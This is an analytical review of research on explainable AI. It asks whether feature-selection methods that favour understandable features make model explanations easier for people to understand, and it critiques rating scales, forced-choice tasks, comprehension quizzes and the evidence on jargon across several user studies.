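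Rossberg and colleagues used ten of the questionnaire's twelve items in their October 2026 user study. They dropped one item about rules because their explanations didn't contain any. They also dropped an item asking whether the explanation included only the most relevant variables, because participants couldn't know what the researchers had left out. Each answer is worth 1 to 5 points, so the total ranges from 10 to 50.

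| Item, shortened | Effect of agreement on the score |
|---|---|
| I have learned something from the explanation | Raises it |
| The relationship between the data and the predictions is vague | Lowers it |
| The structure is not clear | Lowers it |
| It took me a long time to understand | Lowers it |
| It is incomprehensible | Lowers it |
| It provides useful information | Raises it |
| I needed outside help to understand it | Lowers it |
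| It is not interesting | Lowers it |
| It allows me to understand the model's logic | Raises it |
| It makes me believe that the model will predict accurately | Raises it |

Six of these items are about understanding. The other four are about whether the explanation was informative, useful or interesting, and whether it inspired confidence in the model. Clearer features could easily raise scores on the understanding items and lower scores on the others. For example, someone who reads that a model uses "gtp" to predict smoking may feel they have learned something, while they would learn nothing new from "age". If clearer features raised each of the six understanding items by 0.5 points and lowered each of the other four by 0.75, the total would not change.

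The item on accurate predictions is a particular problem, because people who understand that a model relies on flimsy evidence should trust it less. The item on the model's logic is also a problem, because each explanation covers only a single prediction. A reader who thinks that it reveals how the whole model works has probably misunderstood it, but gets a higher score.

Rossberg and colleagues warn that nobody has formally validated the scale they used. This seems to conflict with the 2023 paper, especially as Longo is an author of both papers. One way to reconcile them is that the October study used a shortened version of the scale on a different kind of explanation, so the earlier evidence would not automatically apply.

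These problems make it hard to interpret a study in which two explanations receive similar ratings. In *A Novel Human-Centred Evaluation Approach and an Argument-Based Method*, one group used a model presented as a set of arguments, another used a decision tree, and the two groups' answers to an explainability questionnaire were statistically similar. The arguments may have been as clear as the tree, which many researchers regard as naturally easy to follow, or the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

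In 2020, Holzinger and colleagues proposed a ten-question alternative, the System Causability Scale, for rating an explanation or the interface that presents it. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the scale into Italian, assessed whether its questions covered the right content, and interviewed users about the wording. This is good evidence that people understand the questionnaire, but not that people who rate an explanation highly have understood it.

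Forced choice avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. A generous rater's 3 may express the same opinion as a harsh rater's 2, but both can say which of two explanations they understood better. Rossberg and colleagues also used forced choice in October, and participants favoured the understandability-aware explanations even though the questionnaire showed no significant difference.

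People's choice between two explanations doesn't show how well they understood either one. Everyone might prefer the version with "income" to the version with "character" and still misread it. People may also choose the explanation whose reasons they approve of, or the one that sounds more expert. The result also depends on the alternative. Suh and colleagues came across studies that compared a new method with explanations containing grammatical errors or logical flaws, which almost any method would beat.

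### How to pass a quiz without understanding

Suppose the bank's explanation is "The model predicts refusal because your florbance of 12 is below average." Florbance is an invented word, but anyone can correctly answer that florbance was the reason for the refusal and that the applicant's value was low. On a quiz made of such questions, participants would score the same with clear features as with obscure ones, and a researcher might conclude that clear features make no difference.

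To detect a difference, the quiz has to include questions that readers can answer only if they know what the feature means. For example, it could ask which of four events would change the applicant's florbance. If the feature were debt instead, most people could pick "paying off a credit card".

A good quiz also has to find out whether readers have inferred too much. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. The participants saw explanations of models that estimate a person's risk of a chronic disease, in four formats:

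- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would have led to a different prediction, known as a counterfactual explanation
- the complete model, as a decision tree or an equation

For each format, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one statement that was impossible to infer from the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows that these features matter, but not whether they raise or lower the risk.

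On the answerable statements, 85% of participants were right about the plot, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the complete model. On the unanswerable statements, the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants chose "impossible to infer" less than twice on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight statements. With the bar chart and the complete model, participants who inferred something the explanation didn't show were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

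Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find clear are more likely to mislead them, but their evidence is fairly thin. Participants over-interpreted the counterfactual less than the two easiest formats, but they over-interpreted the complete model, the hardest format, about as often as the easy ones. Each format also had its own statements, and some may have invited over-interpretation more than others. Individuals who did well on the answerable statements also didn't do significantly worse on the rest. The study does show that people can read an explanation correctly and still read too much into it.

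*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examined how this happens, using a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. In initial interviews with nine people, four assumed that a chart of SHAP values showed how the applicant should change each feature. One reasoned that because three features had counted against the applicant, their values must be too low and needed to go up. But a SHAP value describes what the applicant's current value contributed to the score, and doesn't show what a different value would do.

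Someone who reads the bank's letter could make the same mistake. The letter says that an income of 28,000 is below average and counted towards refusal, so the reader might naturally conclude that an income of 30,000 would have helped. It probably would have, but the explanation alone doesn't establish this, because the model might treat all incomes below 35,000 alike.

The researchers then built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks something that the explanation can't answer, the chatbot points this out, explains why, and provides a different explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people. One group saw only an explanation and a short note about it. A second group could question a limited chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't answer but offered no alternative, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new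 applicants without a chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

Some participants saw SHAP charts. Others saw line graphs of how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied.

| Group | Answerable questions, SHAP chart | Unanswerable questions, SHAP chart | Unanswerable questions, line graphs |
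|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limited chatbot | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the Navigator also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. They spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group with no chatbot, and the extra time may account for some of the improvement. It can't account for their lead over the limited chatbot's users, who took almost as long.

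All participants also rated how easy the explanation was to understand, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The ratings alone would not have shown that one group was more than twice as good as another at recognising what they couldn't learn from the explanation.

### Predicting and deciding

An output check tests whether people can follow an explanation to its conclusion. Forward simulation requires more, because the user has to predict the model's output for a new case. Xuan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lage and colleagues in which people did both tasks and also answered questions about how an output would change if the inputs changed.

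A reader can pass the output check, like a simple quiz, without understanding the explanation. If "florbance is below average" appears as a reason for refusal but the prediction is "approve", the reader can correctly object without knowing what florbance is. With only two possible answers, guessing is also right about half the time.

Forward simulation is harder to pass by matching words, but people can pass it by using common sense. Most people would expect a bank's model to approve someone who earns 60,000 and owes 2,000, whether or not they had read an explanation. Clear features make such guesses easier. If people predicted 80% of outputs correctly with clear features and 60% with obscure ones, the explanations might not have contributed to the difference.

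Researchers can measure how much explanations help by giving another group the same cases without them. Suppose participants with explanations scored 80% with clear features and 60% with obscure ones, while those without explanations scored 75% and 55%. The explanations would have added five percentage points in both conditions. The clear features would have made the model easier to predict, but would not have made its explanations more helpful.

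The bank's letter describes one prediction for one person and gives no rule for anyone else, so a reader who declines to guess about a new applicant may have understood the letter better than one who guesses correctly. Forward simulation therefore makes more sense after people have seen several explanations from the same model.

The most direct test is whether explanations help people make better decisions. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, a digital assistant suggested a turn and gave a reason. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and these came with flawed explanations that participants had learned to recognise. For example, if the assistant mentioned the weather, its suggestion was wrong.

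In the first of two experiments, 30 people tried written sentences, highlighted images and decision trees. On average, they liked the sentences best and made the fewest mistakes with them, but an individual's favourite format was not always the one they performed best with. In the second experiment, people made fewer mistakes when the system balanced their preferences against their performance than when it followed their preferences alone.

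Even this test doesn't measure understanding alone. A participant could reject bad advice by looking for the word "weather" and ignoring the rest of the sentence. In real work, the more likely problem is that decisions depend on many things besides the explanation. An experienced loan officer might make excellent decisions without reading the explanations, and an unskilled one might understand them perfectly and still misjudge the applicant.

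A bank would also find it hard to mark the answers, because it knows whether past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. Applicants face different decisions, such as whether to correct a mistake in their records, pay off some debt or try another bank. A study of explanations for applicants would have to test those decisions.

### Why jargon can be satisfying

Psychology provides the strongest evidence that opinions about an explanation can move in opposite directions. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with a total of 6,698 people. Participants read short explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why some sweets give off sparks of light when crushed, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

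The first three experiments used explanations of different quality. A circular explanation only restated the fact, for example by saying that candy can give off visible light because it is crushed. A minimal explanation gave part of the mechanism, and a complete one covered every main step. The researchers wrote each explanation in plain words, with jargon added, and with jargon replacing some of the plain words. In the circular explanation, the jargon was about charged leptons colliding and electromagnetic waves.

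The table shows how many points higher or lower the version with jargon was rated, on average, than the plain version. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Explanation | Satisfying, jargon added | Satisfying, jargon as replacement | Comprehensible, jargon added | Comprehensible, jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68* | +0.40* | −0.10 | −0.48* |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31* | −0.60* | −0.94* |
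| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39* | −0.55* | −0.83* |

Replacing plain words with jargon made people rate explanations as more satisfying only when the explanations were circular. They also rated those circular explanations as less comprehensible with jargon than without it. The researchers asked people how comprehensible each explanation was but didn't test what they had understood, so the study shows only that ratings of satisfaction and comprehensibility can conflict.

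Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Someone who reads that candles cause cancer by changing "base excision repair" may not know what that is, but assumes it is the missing step. The next three experiments supported this account. Readers saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this difference statistically accounted for some of the extra satisfaction in one experiment and all of it in the other two.

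The researchers also considered whether jargon makes explanations more satisfying because it makes the writer seem more expert. Jargon did make the writer seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, and those didn't become more satisfying. People also weren't learning anything from the technical terms, since jargon still made incomplete explanations more satisfying when the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with the made-up word "dryholysis". The effect also remained when they presented the explanations as social media posts.

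Two tasks reduced the effect. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question about the phenomenon, and then rated the explanation again. The published estimates imply that jargon raised ratings of circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and 0.55 after it. In another experiment, participants tried to write their own explanation before rating the original again, and the increase from jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Trying to use an explanation seems to make people notice what it leaves out.

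The last experiment gives the strongest reason to be wary of relying on perceived understanding, because it suggests that people are poor judges of how well they can explain something they have just read. Participants predicted, before and after writing an explanation, how good others would think it was, and a new group then rated the explanations. Among people who had read jargon but didn't reproduce it, predictions made before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings (a correlation of 0.06), and the correlation rose to only 0.16 after writing. The correlations were also low for people who had read plain explanations, at 0.15 before writing and 0.30 afterwards. The new raters were not experts, and jargon impressed them too, so their ratings don't measure the true quality of the explanations.

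Explanations based on features also have gaps. For example, "The model predicts that this person smokes because their gtp of 127.00 is above average" doesn't explain why gtp should indicate smoking, but a reader might assume that a medical term has some medical connection. In the October study, weight was one of the features that replaced gtp. "Because their weight is above average" is easier to understand, so it is also easier to notice that the explanation doesn't include why heavier people would be more likely to smoke.

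A satisfaction scale could hide a real benefit of clearer features, or even make it look like a harm. Suppose clearer features raised scores on a good comprehension quiz from 60% to 75% but lowered average satisfaction from 4.5 to 4.1. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would conclude that the clearer features had made the explanations worse.

Whether this would happen depends on how readers see such explanations. If "because their gtp is above average" strikes them as an empty reason, like a circular explanation, the jargon should make it more satisfying. If they see it as part of a real mechanism, the results for minimal explanations suggest that jargon would either not affect satisfaction or reduce it. Cruz and Lombrozo studied explanations of science rather than of models, so we can't tell from their experiments which would happen.

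Jargon could similarly distort the total score on the questionnaire that Rossberg and colleagues used, so reporting the six items on understanding separately would help.

### Why researchers should still ask for opinions

Opinions are easy to collect because a researcher can attach the statement "this explanation is easy to understand" to any explanation in any subject, whereas a quiz needs new questions and answers for each one. For their 2024 study, Xuan and colleagues wrote separate statements for every format and refined their materials in pilot studies with 12 fellow researchers and 15 online participants.

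People's opinions of an explanation also give some indication of how well they understand it. In the same study, people rated the plot and the bar chart easiest, and they read those two formats most accurately. The ratings failed only as a guide to what people wrongly inferred. A developer with twenty draft explanations and little money can reasonably use ratings to pick the few worth testing properly.

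A more basic reason to ask for opinions is that an explanation has no effect on people who don't read it, and applicants who find a bank's letter tedious or insulting may stop after the first line. A quiz in a paid study won't reveal this, because the participants have to read the text. Opinions can also show when an honest explanation feels unsatisfactory. In the 2026 study, people who were told only what a SHAP chart couldn't answer rated it as less detailed than people who weren't told. This drop didn't occur with the full Navigator, which also supplied the missing information.

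Finally, knowing that you haven't understood something is useful. Cruz and Lombrozo found in several experiments that jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Applicants who are puzzled by "character" may phone the bank to ask what it means, but they have no reason to call if they wrongly believe they understand it.

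## Do more understandable features produce more understandable explanations?

In September 2026, Rossberg and colleagues showed explanations from both kinds of model to 126 adults in Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. When people rated explanations one at a time, those with clearer features scored only slightly higher, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But people who saw two explanations side by side usually said they better understood the one with clearer features.

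### How the study worked

The researchers took ten cases from each dataset and produced two explanations of each case, one from the understandability-aware model and one from the importance-only model, for a total of 40 explanations. In one, the model predicts that a customer will change phone companies because "their Contract is Month-to-month, their Internet Service is Fibre optic", they have no technical support, and their monthly charges of 96.05 are above average. The explanation ends with the caveat that the customer's total charges of 1740.70 are below average, which "detracted from this prediction". The researchers ran the explanations through a grammar checker, but a few awkward phrases remained, such as "their Tech Support is no".

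Each participant did one of two tasks, assigned at random. Some rated explanations one at a time, using the ten-item questionnaire with totals from 10 to 50. They saw two explanations of each kind for each dataset. The others saw five pairs of explanations for each dataset and picked the one they understood better in each pair. Both explanations in a pair were about the same case.

The researchers removed three people who were not English speakers and four with unusual response times. This left 59 people who rated explanations and 60 who chose between them.

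| Result | Telco | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, understandability-aware | 29.55 | 31.16 |
| Average rating, importance-only | 28.52 | 31.08 |
| Difference | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | −0.45 to 2.51 | −0.80 to 0.97 |
| p-value for the ratings | .171 | .851 |
| Choices for understandability-aware | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Choices for importance-only | 115 of 300 | 100 of 300 |
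| p-value for the choices | .002 | below .001 |

These averages and p-values come from mixed-effects models, regressions that account for repeated answers from the same person or about the same item. Treating a generous rater's four high scores for each dataset as independent opinions would exaggerate the evidence. A p-value of .171 means that if the features made no difference to the ratings, a gap of at least 1.03 points in either direction would occur about 17% of the time.

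On average, people rated both versions close to neutral. Answering "neutral" to all ten items gives a score of 30, and all four averages are within 1.5 points of that. A gain of 1.03 points is about the same as one reader raising one of the ten answers by one step.

### Small sample or small effect?

Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may not have been significant because the sample was small. This is plausible for the telco data, where the confidence interval includes gains of up to 2.5 points. A larger study might well find a real gain of one or two points.

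A small sample can't fully explain the results on the medical data. The interval's upper end is 0.97, so the results are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about one point on a scale that spans 40 points. More participants would narrow the interval and might show that clearer features have some effect on the total, but the effect would probably be very small.

The standard errors support the same conclusion. A calculation from the published figures suggests that this design had about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.1 points on the telco data or 1.3 points on the medical data. If the true gain on the medical data were 0.08 points, the study would have needed more than 14,000 people for the same chance of detecting it.

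However, the model behind these intervals assumes that clearer features change everyone's rating by the same amount. If they raised some people's ratings by three points and lowered other people's by three, the average change would be near zero, and the published interval would be too narrow. Also, only six of the ten items are about understanding, so a change in understanding might not show up in the total.

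Ratings varied widely between people. Stable differences between raters made up 55% of the variation that explanation type did not account for in the telco data, and 80% in the medical data. The authors recommend looking for the causes of these differences, but the differences are not evidence of a moderator. If a harsh rater gives both versions 22 and a generous one gives both 38, their scores differ even though the features made no difference to either rater.

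The 80% suggests that people gave much the same score to every medical explanation. All the explanations followed the same template, so some raters may have been judging how clear the template was rather than how understandable the features were.

### From log-odds to percentages

The results for people's choices are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive values here mean that people favoured the understandability-aware explanation.

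For the telco data, the estimate is 0.60. To turn this into a probability, first undo the logarithm, which gives odds of e^0.60 = 1.82. Then divide the odds by one plus the odds:

1.82 / (1 + 1.82) = 64.5%

But people chose the understandability-aware explanation 185 times out of 300, or 61.7%. The two figures differ because 64.5% describes a person with average log-odds, whereas 61.7% is the average over everyone's choices. According to the model, people's log-odds vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 1.08. The table shows what this means for three people.

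| Person | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the understandability-aware explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.48 | 38% |
| Average | 0.60 | 65% |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.68 | 84% |

The person below the average has a probability about 26 percentage points lower than the average person's, but the person above has one only about 20 points higher, because probabilities have less room to rise as they approach 100%. The average over everyone is therefore lower than the figure for the average person. The model's estimates imply an average of about 62%, close to the observed 61.7%. The medical data show a similar gap, with a model figure of 71.6% for the average person and an observed share of 66.7%.

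The spread between people matters more than this small discrepancy. In the model, people's log-odds follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, a calculation from the published figures suggests that about 29% of people lean towards the importance-only explanations on the telco data. The share is about 22% on the medical data, where the average log-odds is 0.92 and the standard deviation between people is 1.17.

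Unlike the differences between generous and harsh raters, this variation is something a moderator might explain. Perhaps the people who preferred explanations with "gtp" knew what it was, or took technical language as a sign of a good model. The published analysis includes no participant characteristics, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The 29% and 22% are rough estimates because each person made only five choices per dataset, and some of those who lean towards the importance-only version may do so very slightly. Every pair also showed the same two lists of features, so someone with a strong opinion about one feature, such as a dislike of seeing weight in a medical explanation, could have made the same choice five times for that reason alone.

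### Why the two tasks disagreed

Rossberg and colleagues trust the choices more than the ratings, arguing that a direct comparison is more sensitive and that the questionnaire is unvalidated and probably noisier. They conclude that choosing features partly for understandability can make explanations more understandable with little loss of performance.

There is considerable support for this. The choice task asked people directly about understanding, whereas the questionnaire also asked whether the explanation was interesting. The preference appeared in both datasets, and only one of the ten telco pairs and two of the ten medical pairs went the other way. The p-values are low enough that running four tests isn't a serious worry. Both rating differences, though tiny, were also in the expected direction.

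We can check whether the two results are consistent if we assume that people choose between two explanations by privately rating each one, with the same random variation as in the rating task, and picking the one they rate higher. The published estimates then imply how often people should pick the understandability-aware version.

| Share choosing the understandability-aware version | Telco | Medical |
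|---|---|---|
| Implied by the estimated gain in ratings | 55% | 51% |
| Implied by the top of the confidence interval | 62% | 58% |
| Observed | 62% | 67% |

The ratings and choices on the telco data don't really conflict, because a gain near the top of the interval would produce roughly the choices that people made. On the medical data, people chose the understandability-aware version more often than even the largest gain that fits the ratings would explain.

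One possible explanation for the gap is the authors' view that people compare explanations more precisely when they see both at once. An explanation that is only slightly better could then be chosen most of the time. If so, the medical result is real, but it shows a consistent improvement, not necessarily a large one.

The side-by-side format may also have changed what people paid attention to. Three of the five medical features were the same in both versions, so readers would naturally have looked at the two that differed. An unfamiliar term like "gtp" stands out next to "age", but someone who reads it in a single explanation may pass over it. Hospital patients and bank customers normally receive one explanation, so the rating task is closer to real life in this respect.

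The authors also wonder whether people prefer technical terms in medical explanations because such terms make the model seem competent. This would explain why the ratings barely changed on the medical data, but not why the choices favoured the plainer version more strongly there than on the telco data. The study is too small to establish a difference between the two datasets on either task.

Neither task had right answers, so these results don't measure comprehension. Rossberg and colleagues recommend testing objective comprehension in future, which makes their remark that the results "strongly indicate" more understandable explanations seem too confident. The results are strong evidence only that people feel they understand one version better when they can see both.

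### Two explanations of two models

The researchers trained a separate forest on each set of features, so each version of the explanation described a different model, whereas a comparison of explanations normally uses the same model for both. A participant who preferred one version could have been judging the model rather than the explanation.

Suppose one bank refuses a loan because of "character" and another because of "income". Most applicants would prefer the second bank's explanation, some because they know what income is and others because they think banks should lend based on it. The instruction to choose the explanation they "understood better" should reduce the second kind of preference, but people often say they don't understand a decision when they mean they disagree with it.

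The way the researchers selected the features makes this worse. Understandability scores partly measure approval, so a feature could have been selected partly because it seemed fair and relevant. If participants then preferred explanations that contained it, that may be because they approved of the feature.

The versions may also have differed in structure. The template adds a caveat only when some features count against the prediction, and those features can differ between models. For the same case, one explanation could list five supporting features while the other lists three and adds a caveat about the remaining two.

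Overlap between the models' features would also have made the effect look smaller than it was. The two telco models shared two of their five features, and the two medical models shared three, so much of the text was the same in both versions. The authors mention this as a possible reason for the weak results.

The medical study replaced fewer features than the telco study, but the replacements were larger improvements in understandability. The average understandability score of the medical features rose by 0.25. Only two of the five features changed, so the new ones scored about 0.63 points higher on average than those they replaced. On the telco data, three features changed and the average rose by 0.20, or about 0.33 points per replacement. The larger improvements may be why the preference was stronger in the medical study, but they make it more puzzling that the medical ratings did not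 change.

There were also effectively only two comparisons, one for each dataset. The ten cases for each dataset show that the preference didn't depend on a particular customer or patient, but every explanation from a given model used the same five features. A different pair of feature lists might give a different result, and adding participants wouldn't reveal this if they all read about the same lists.

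### Knowing what height is

The understandability-aware medical model relied most on height. People know what height is and can judge whether 190 centimetres is tall, but it isn't obvious why tall people would be more likely to smoke. Height may partly stand in for sex, if men in the data smoke more than women, but the explanation doesn't show this. Height also appeared in the importance-only explanations, so choosing more understandable features didn't remove the unexplained link between height and smoking.

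The telco example has a similar problem. The customer's low total charges made the model less confident that the customer would leave. The phrase "total charges" is clear, but a reader might have expected the opposite effect. Total charges of 1740.70 at 96.05 a month suggest about 18 months with the company, and people might well assume that newer customers are more likely to leave. The importance-only model used tenure, which records the length of the relationship directly. Tenure lost its place because it had a lower understandability score than total charges. The word "tenure" itself may have caused the low score, in which case renaming the feature "months as a customer" would have been an easy fix.

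Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied familiar features whose role makes no obvious sense. They trained simple models to predict whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, using the words in each review as features. Some of the most useful words had surprising associations. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because happy customers write that they have had no problems. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because people rarely mention fit unless a part doesn't fit.

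The researchers gave each of 300 people four words of this kind. Participants judged whether the word suggested a positive or negative review, then listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. They also decided whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. One group had no help. The other groups had one or two of the following tools:

- a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative
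- a selection of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems"

People without help chose the right direction 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Only 25% both chose the right direction and accepted the word as strong evidence. The table shows which tools made a statistically significant improvement.

| Tools | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Listed valid situations |
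|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = .056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result for the group with no help is partly due to the choice of words. Qu and colleagues looked for words whose ordinary meaning would mislead people or give them no clue, so the 50% doesn't measure how often familiar features are confusing. This group also had to guess the direction, which an explanation of a prediction would normally give them.

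The pie chart more closely resembles the explanations that Rossberg and colleagues tested, because it shows which prediction a feature supports without saying why. People who saw it learned the direction and accepted that the word was good evidence, but they were not significantly better than the group with no help at describing why a reviewer would use the word that way, and they did not feel that they understood the system better. Someone who reads "because their height is above average" similarly learns the direction but not the reason.

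People who had the pie chart with either the phrases or the reviews did report better understanding, and they found the system more helpful and trustworthy. The pie chart alone gave no evidence of how people used the word. In a table of medical data, the equivalent evidence might be a sentence explaining that height is related to sex, and sex to smoking.

Familiar features could even make it harder to notice that an explanation doesn't say why a feature matters. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered. It is easier to make up a reason for height than for gtp, and a reader who does so may find the explanation clear while believing something false about the model.

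### Easier features or easier explanations?

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured comprehension by asking people to predict a system's decisions. They told 127 people about an app called SafeLimit, which estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app uses five features. Two of them, gender and whether the person's stomach is full or empty, are categorical, with two possible values each. The other three are the person's weight, units of alcohol, and time spent drinking.

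Participants first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases, seeing the correct answer after each prediction. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only the outcome. Everyone then predicted the app's answers in another 40 cases without feedback or explanations.

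Over both stages, people who saw counterfactual explanations got 63.6% of the cases right, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. Accuracy was highest in the cases about gender. It rose between the two stages for gender and stomach-fullness but not for the three numerical features.

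People found it easier to learn how the app treated gender than how it treated weight, whether or not they saw explanations of its decisions. The advantage of categorical features did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .335), and the control group saw no explanations. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's summary, which says that people understand explanations more readily when they refer to categorical features. Warren and colleagues also say that they can't attribute the improvement between the two stages to the explanations.

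For a bank, this would mean that clear features make the model easier to predict without making its letters more useful. But the evidence is too weak to settle this, because with only about 42 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in how much the explanations helped with each kind of feature.

*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), Warren's doctoral thesis, covers this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 participants. It again concludes that people more easily understand explanations about categorical features.

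These experiments also varied how hard the features were to reason about, which is different from understandability as the scale measures it. People know what weight is as well as they know what gender is, but weight is harder to reason about because it can take many values and the point at which it changes the answer depends on the other features. In the second stage of the 2022 experiment, accuracy was lowest for weight and duration, which had 36 and 60 different values in the materials, and higher for units, which had only a few.

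Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022) responded to this problem in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* by converting the numerical features in an explanation into categories. Rossberg and colleagues' template does something similar by describing numbers as above or below average. Because it did this for both versions, the template may have already removed some of the difficulty that clearer features would have removed.

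Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kirfel and Liefgreen in which how comprehensible people found an explanation depended on whether it used features that a person could change. An applicant might therefore react differently to an explanation about debt than to one about age, despite knowing what both words mean. The final Feature Understandability Scale has no item on whether a person can change a feature.

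The SafeLimit results may also help explain why people were lukewarm about both the understandability-aware and the importance-only explanations. On a satisfaction scale from 8 to 40, people rated the counterfactual explanations 27.8 on average and the causal ones 22.8, even though the two kinds led to similar accuracy. The control group, which saw only statements such as "John is over the limit", rated those statements 25.9. Both versions that Rossberg and colleagues tested used the same "because" form as the causal explanations. If readers find that form unsatisfying, more understandable features may not raise their ratings much.

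### Keeping the features and adding the reasons

A developer could also tell readers more about a model's features without changing the model. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tried this in a laboratory study of 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. The participants advised a fictional customer about a car insurance quote. Every version of the study's website used the same model and showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the customer's price, based on SHAP values.

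Half the participants saw added context. A note beside each feature, written by an insurance expert, described how that feature can affect prices in general. An introduction explained how the system worked and how to read the page, and a separate card stated that the model didn't use gender. The researchers also gave half the participants tools for exploring the explanations, such as a way to see the price for a different car. This produced four groups of 20, with context, exploration tools, both or neither.

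Everyone answered 22 questions about the explanations with "true", "false" or "I don't know", and then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| Measure | Without context | With context | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 22 | 14.34 | 15.49 | .06 |
| Satisfaction | 3.96 | 4.68 | .0003 |

Context clearly made people more satisfied, by almost 0.9 standard deviations, and probably helped them understand a little more, raising correct answers by about 0.4 standard deviations. Exploration tools also raised satisfaction, from 4.11 to 4.53, but people who had them answered slightly fewer questions correctly (14.68 compared with 15.13), a difference that was not significant. If Bove and colleagues had measured only satisfaction, both additions would have looked successful.

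We can't tell how much the expert's notes helped, though they address the same gap as the puzzle about height. The researchers tested all the context together, and they acknowledge that they had too few participants to separate its parts. The questions were also better suited to the other parts. They asked which information the system used, whether a feature had raised or lowered the price, and whether the same feature would affect another person differently. The introduction and the card about gender bear directly on some of these. None of the questions asked why a feature mattered, which the notes were meant to explain.

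*ContextualSHAP* (2025) also used ratings to compare SHAP charts alone, charts with generic text, and charts with text that a language model wrote for the context. Laypeople felt they understood more with each addition, but the questionnaire measured only perceived understanding.

In a test of the software described in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), participants worked with artificial data and complained that the explanations were hard to follow. They suggested using meaningful feature names and a realistic setting, such as a loan application. This suggestion is sensible, but it combines two changes. A realistic setting would help people see why a feature matters, which better names alone might not do.

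A hospital that wanted to explain its smoking model could therefore replace gtp with weight, as the understandability-aware method did, or keep gtp and add a sentence about what the enzyme is and why it might be connected with smoking. Adding the sentence would leave the model's predictions unchanged and might help readers see how the feature relates to smoking, which "height" alone does not. It would also make the explanation longer, and the hospital would need someone who knew the reason for the connection.

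## Does the effect depend on users' domain knowledge and education?

A nurse who reads that a model predicted smoking because of a high gtp probably already knows what gtp is. She doesn't need a sentence explaining the enzyme, and she may not want the hospital to replace gtp with weight. A patient with no medical training might welcome either change. Clear features therefore seem likely to help patients more than nurses. This could happen for two reasons, but only one would make domain knowledge a moderator of the effect Rossberg and colleagues asked about.

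### One score, two audiences

The Feature Understandability Scale measures how well raters think they understand a feature, so its scores already reflect the raters' knowledge. Suppose nurses give gtp a score of 4.8 and patients give it 2.0. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 3.4, and a developer who saw only the mean could not distinguish gtp from a feature that everyone rates 3.4. The mean also depends on who answers the survey. With three nurses and 27 patients, it would be 2.28.

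Now suppose the hospital replaces gtp with weight, which both groups rate 4.8. Suppose also that each extra point of understandability raises every reader's comprehension quiz score by ten percentage points.

| | Nurses | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score for gtp | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Score for weight | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Improvement in the score | 0 | 2.8 |
| Gain on the quiz | 0 percentage points | 28 percentage points |

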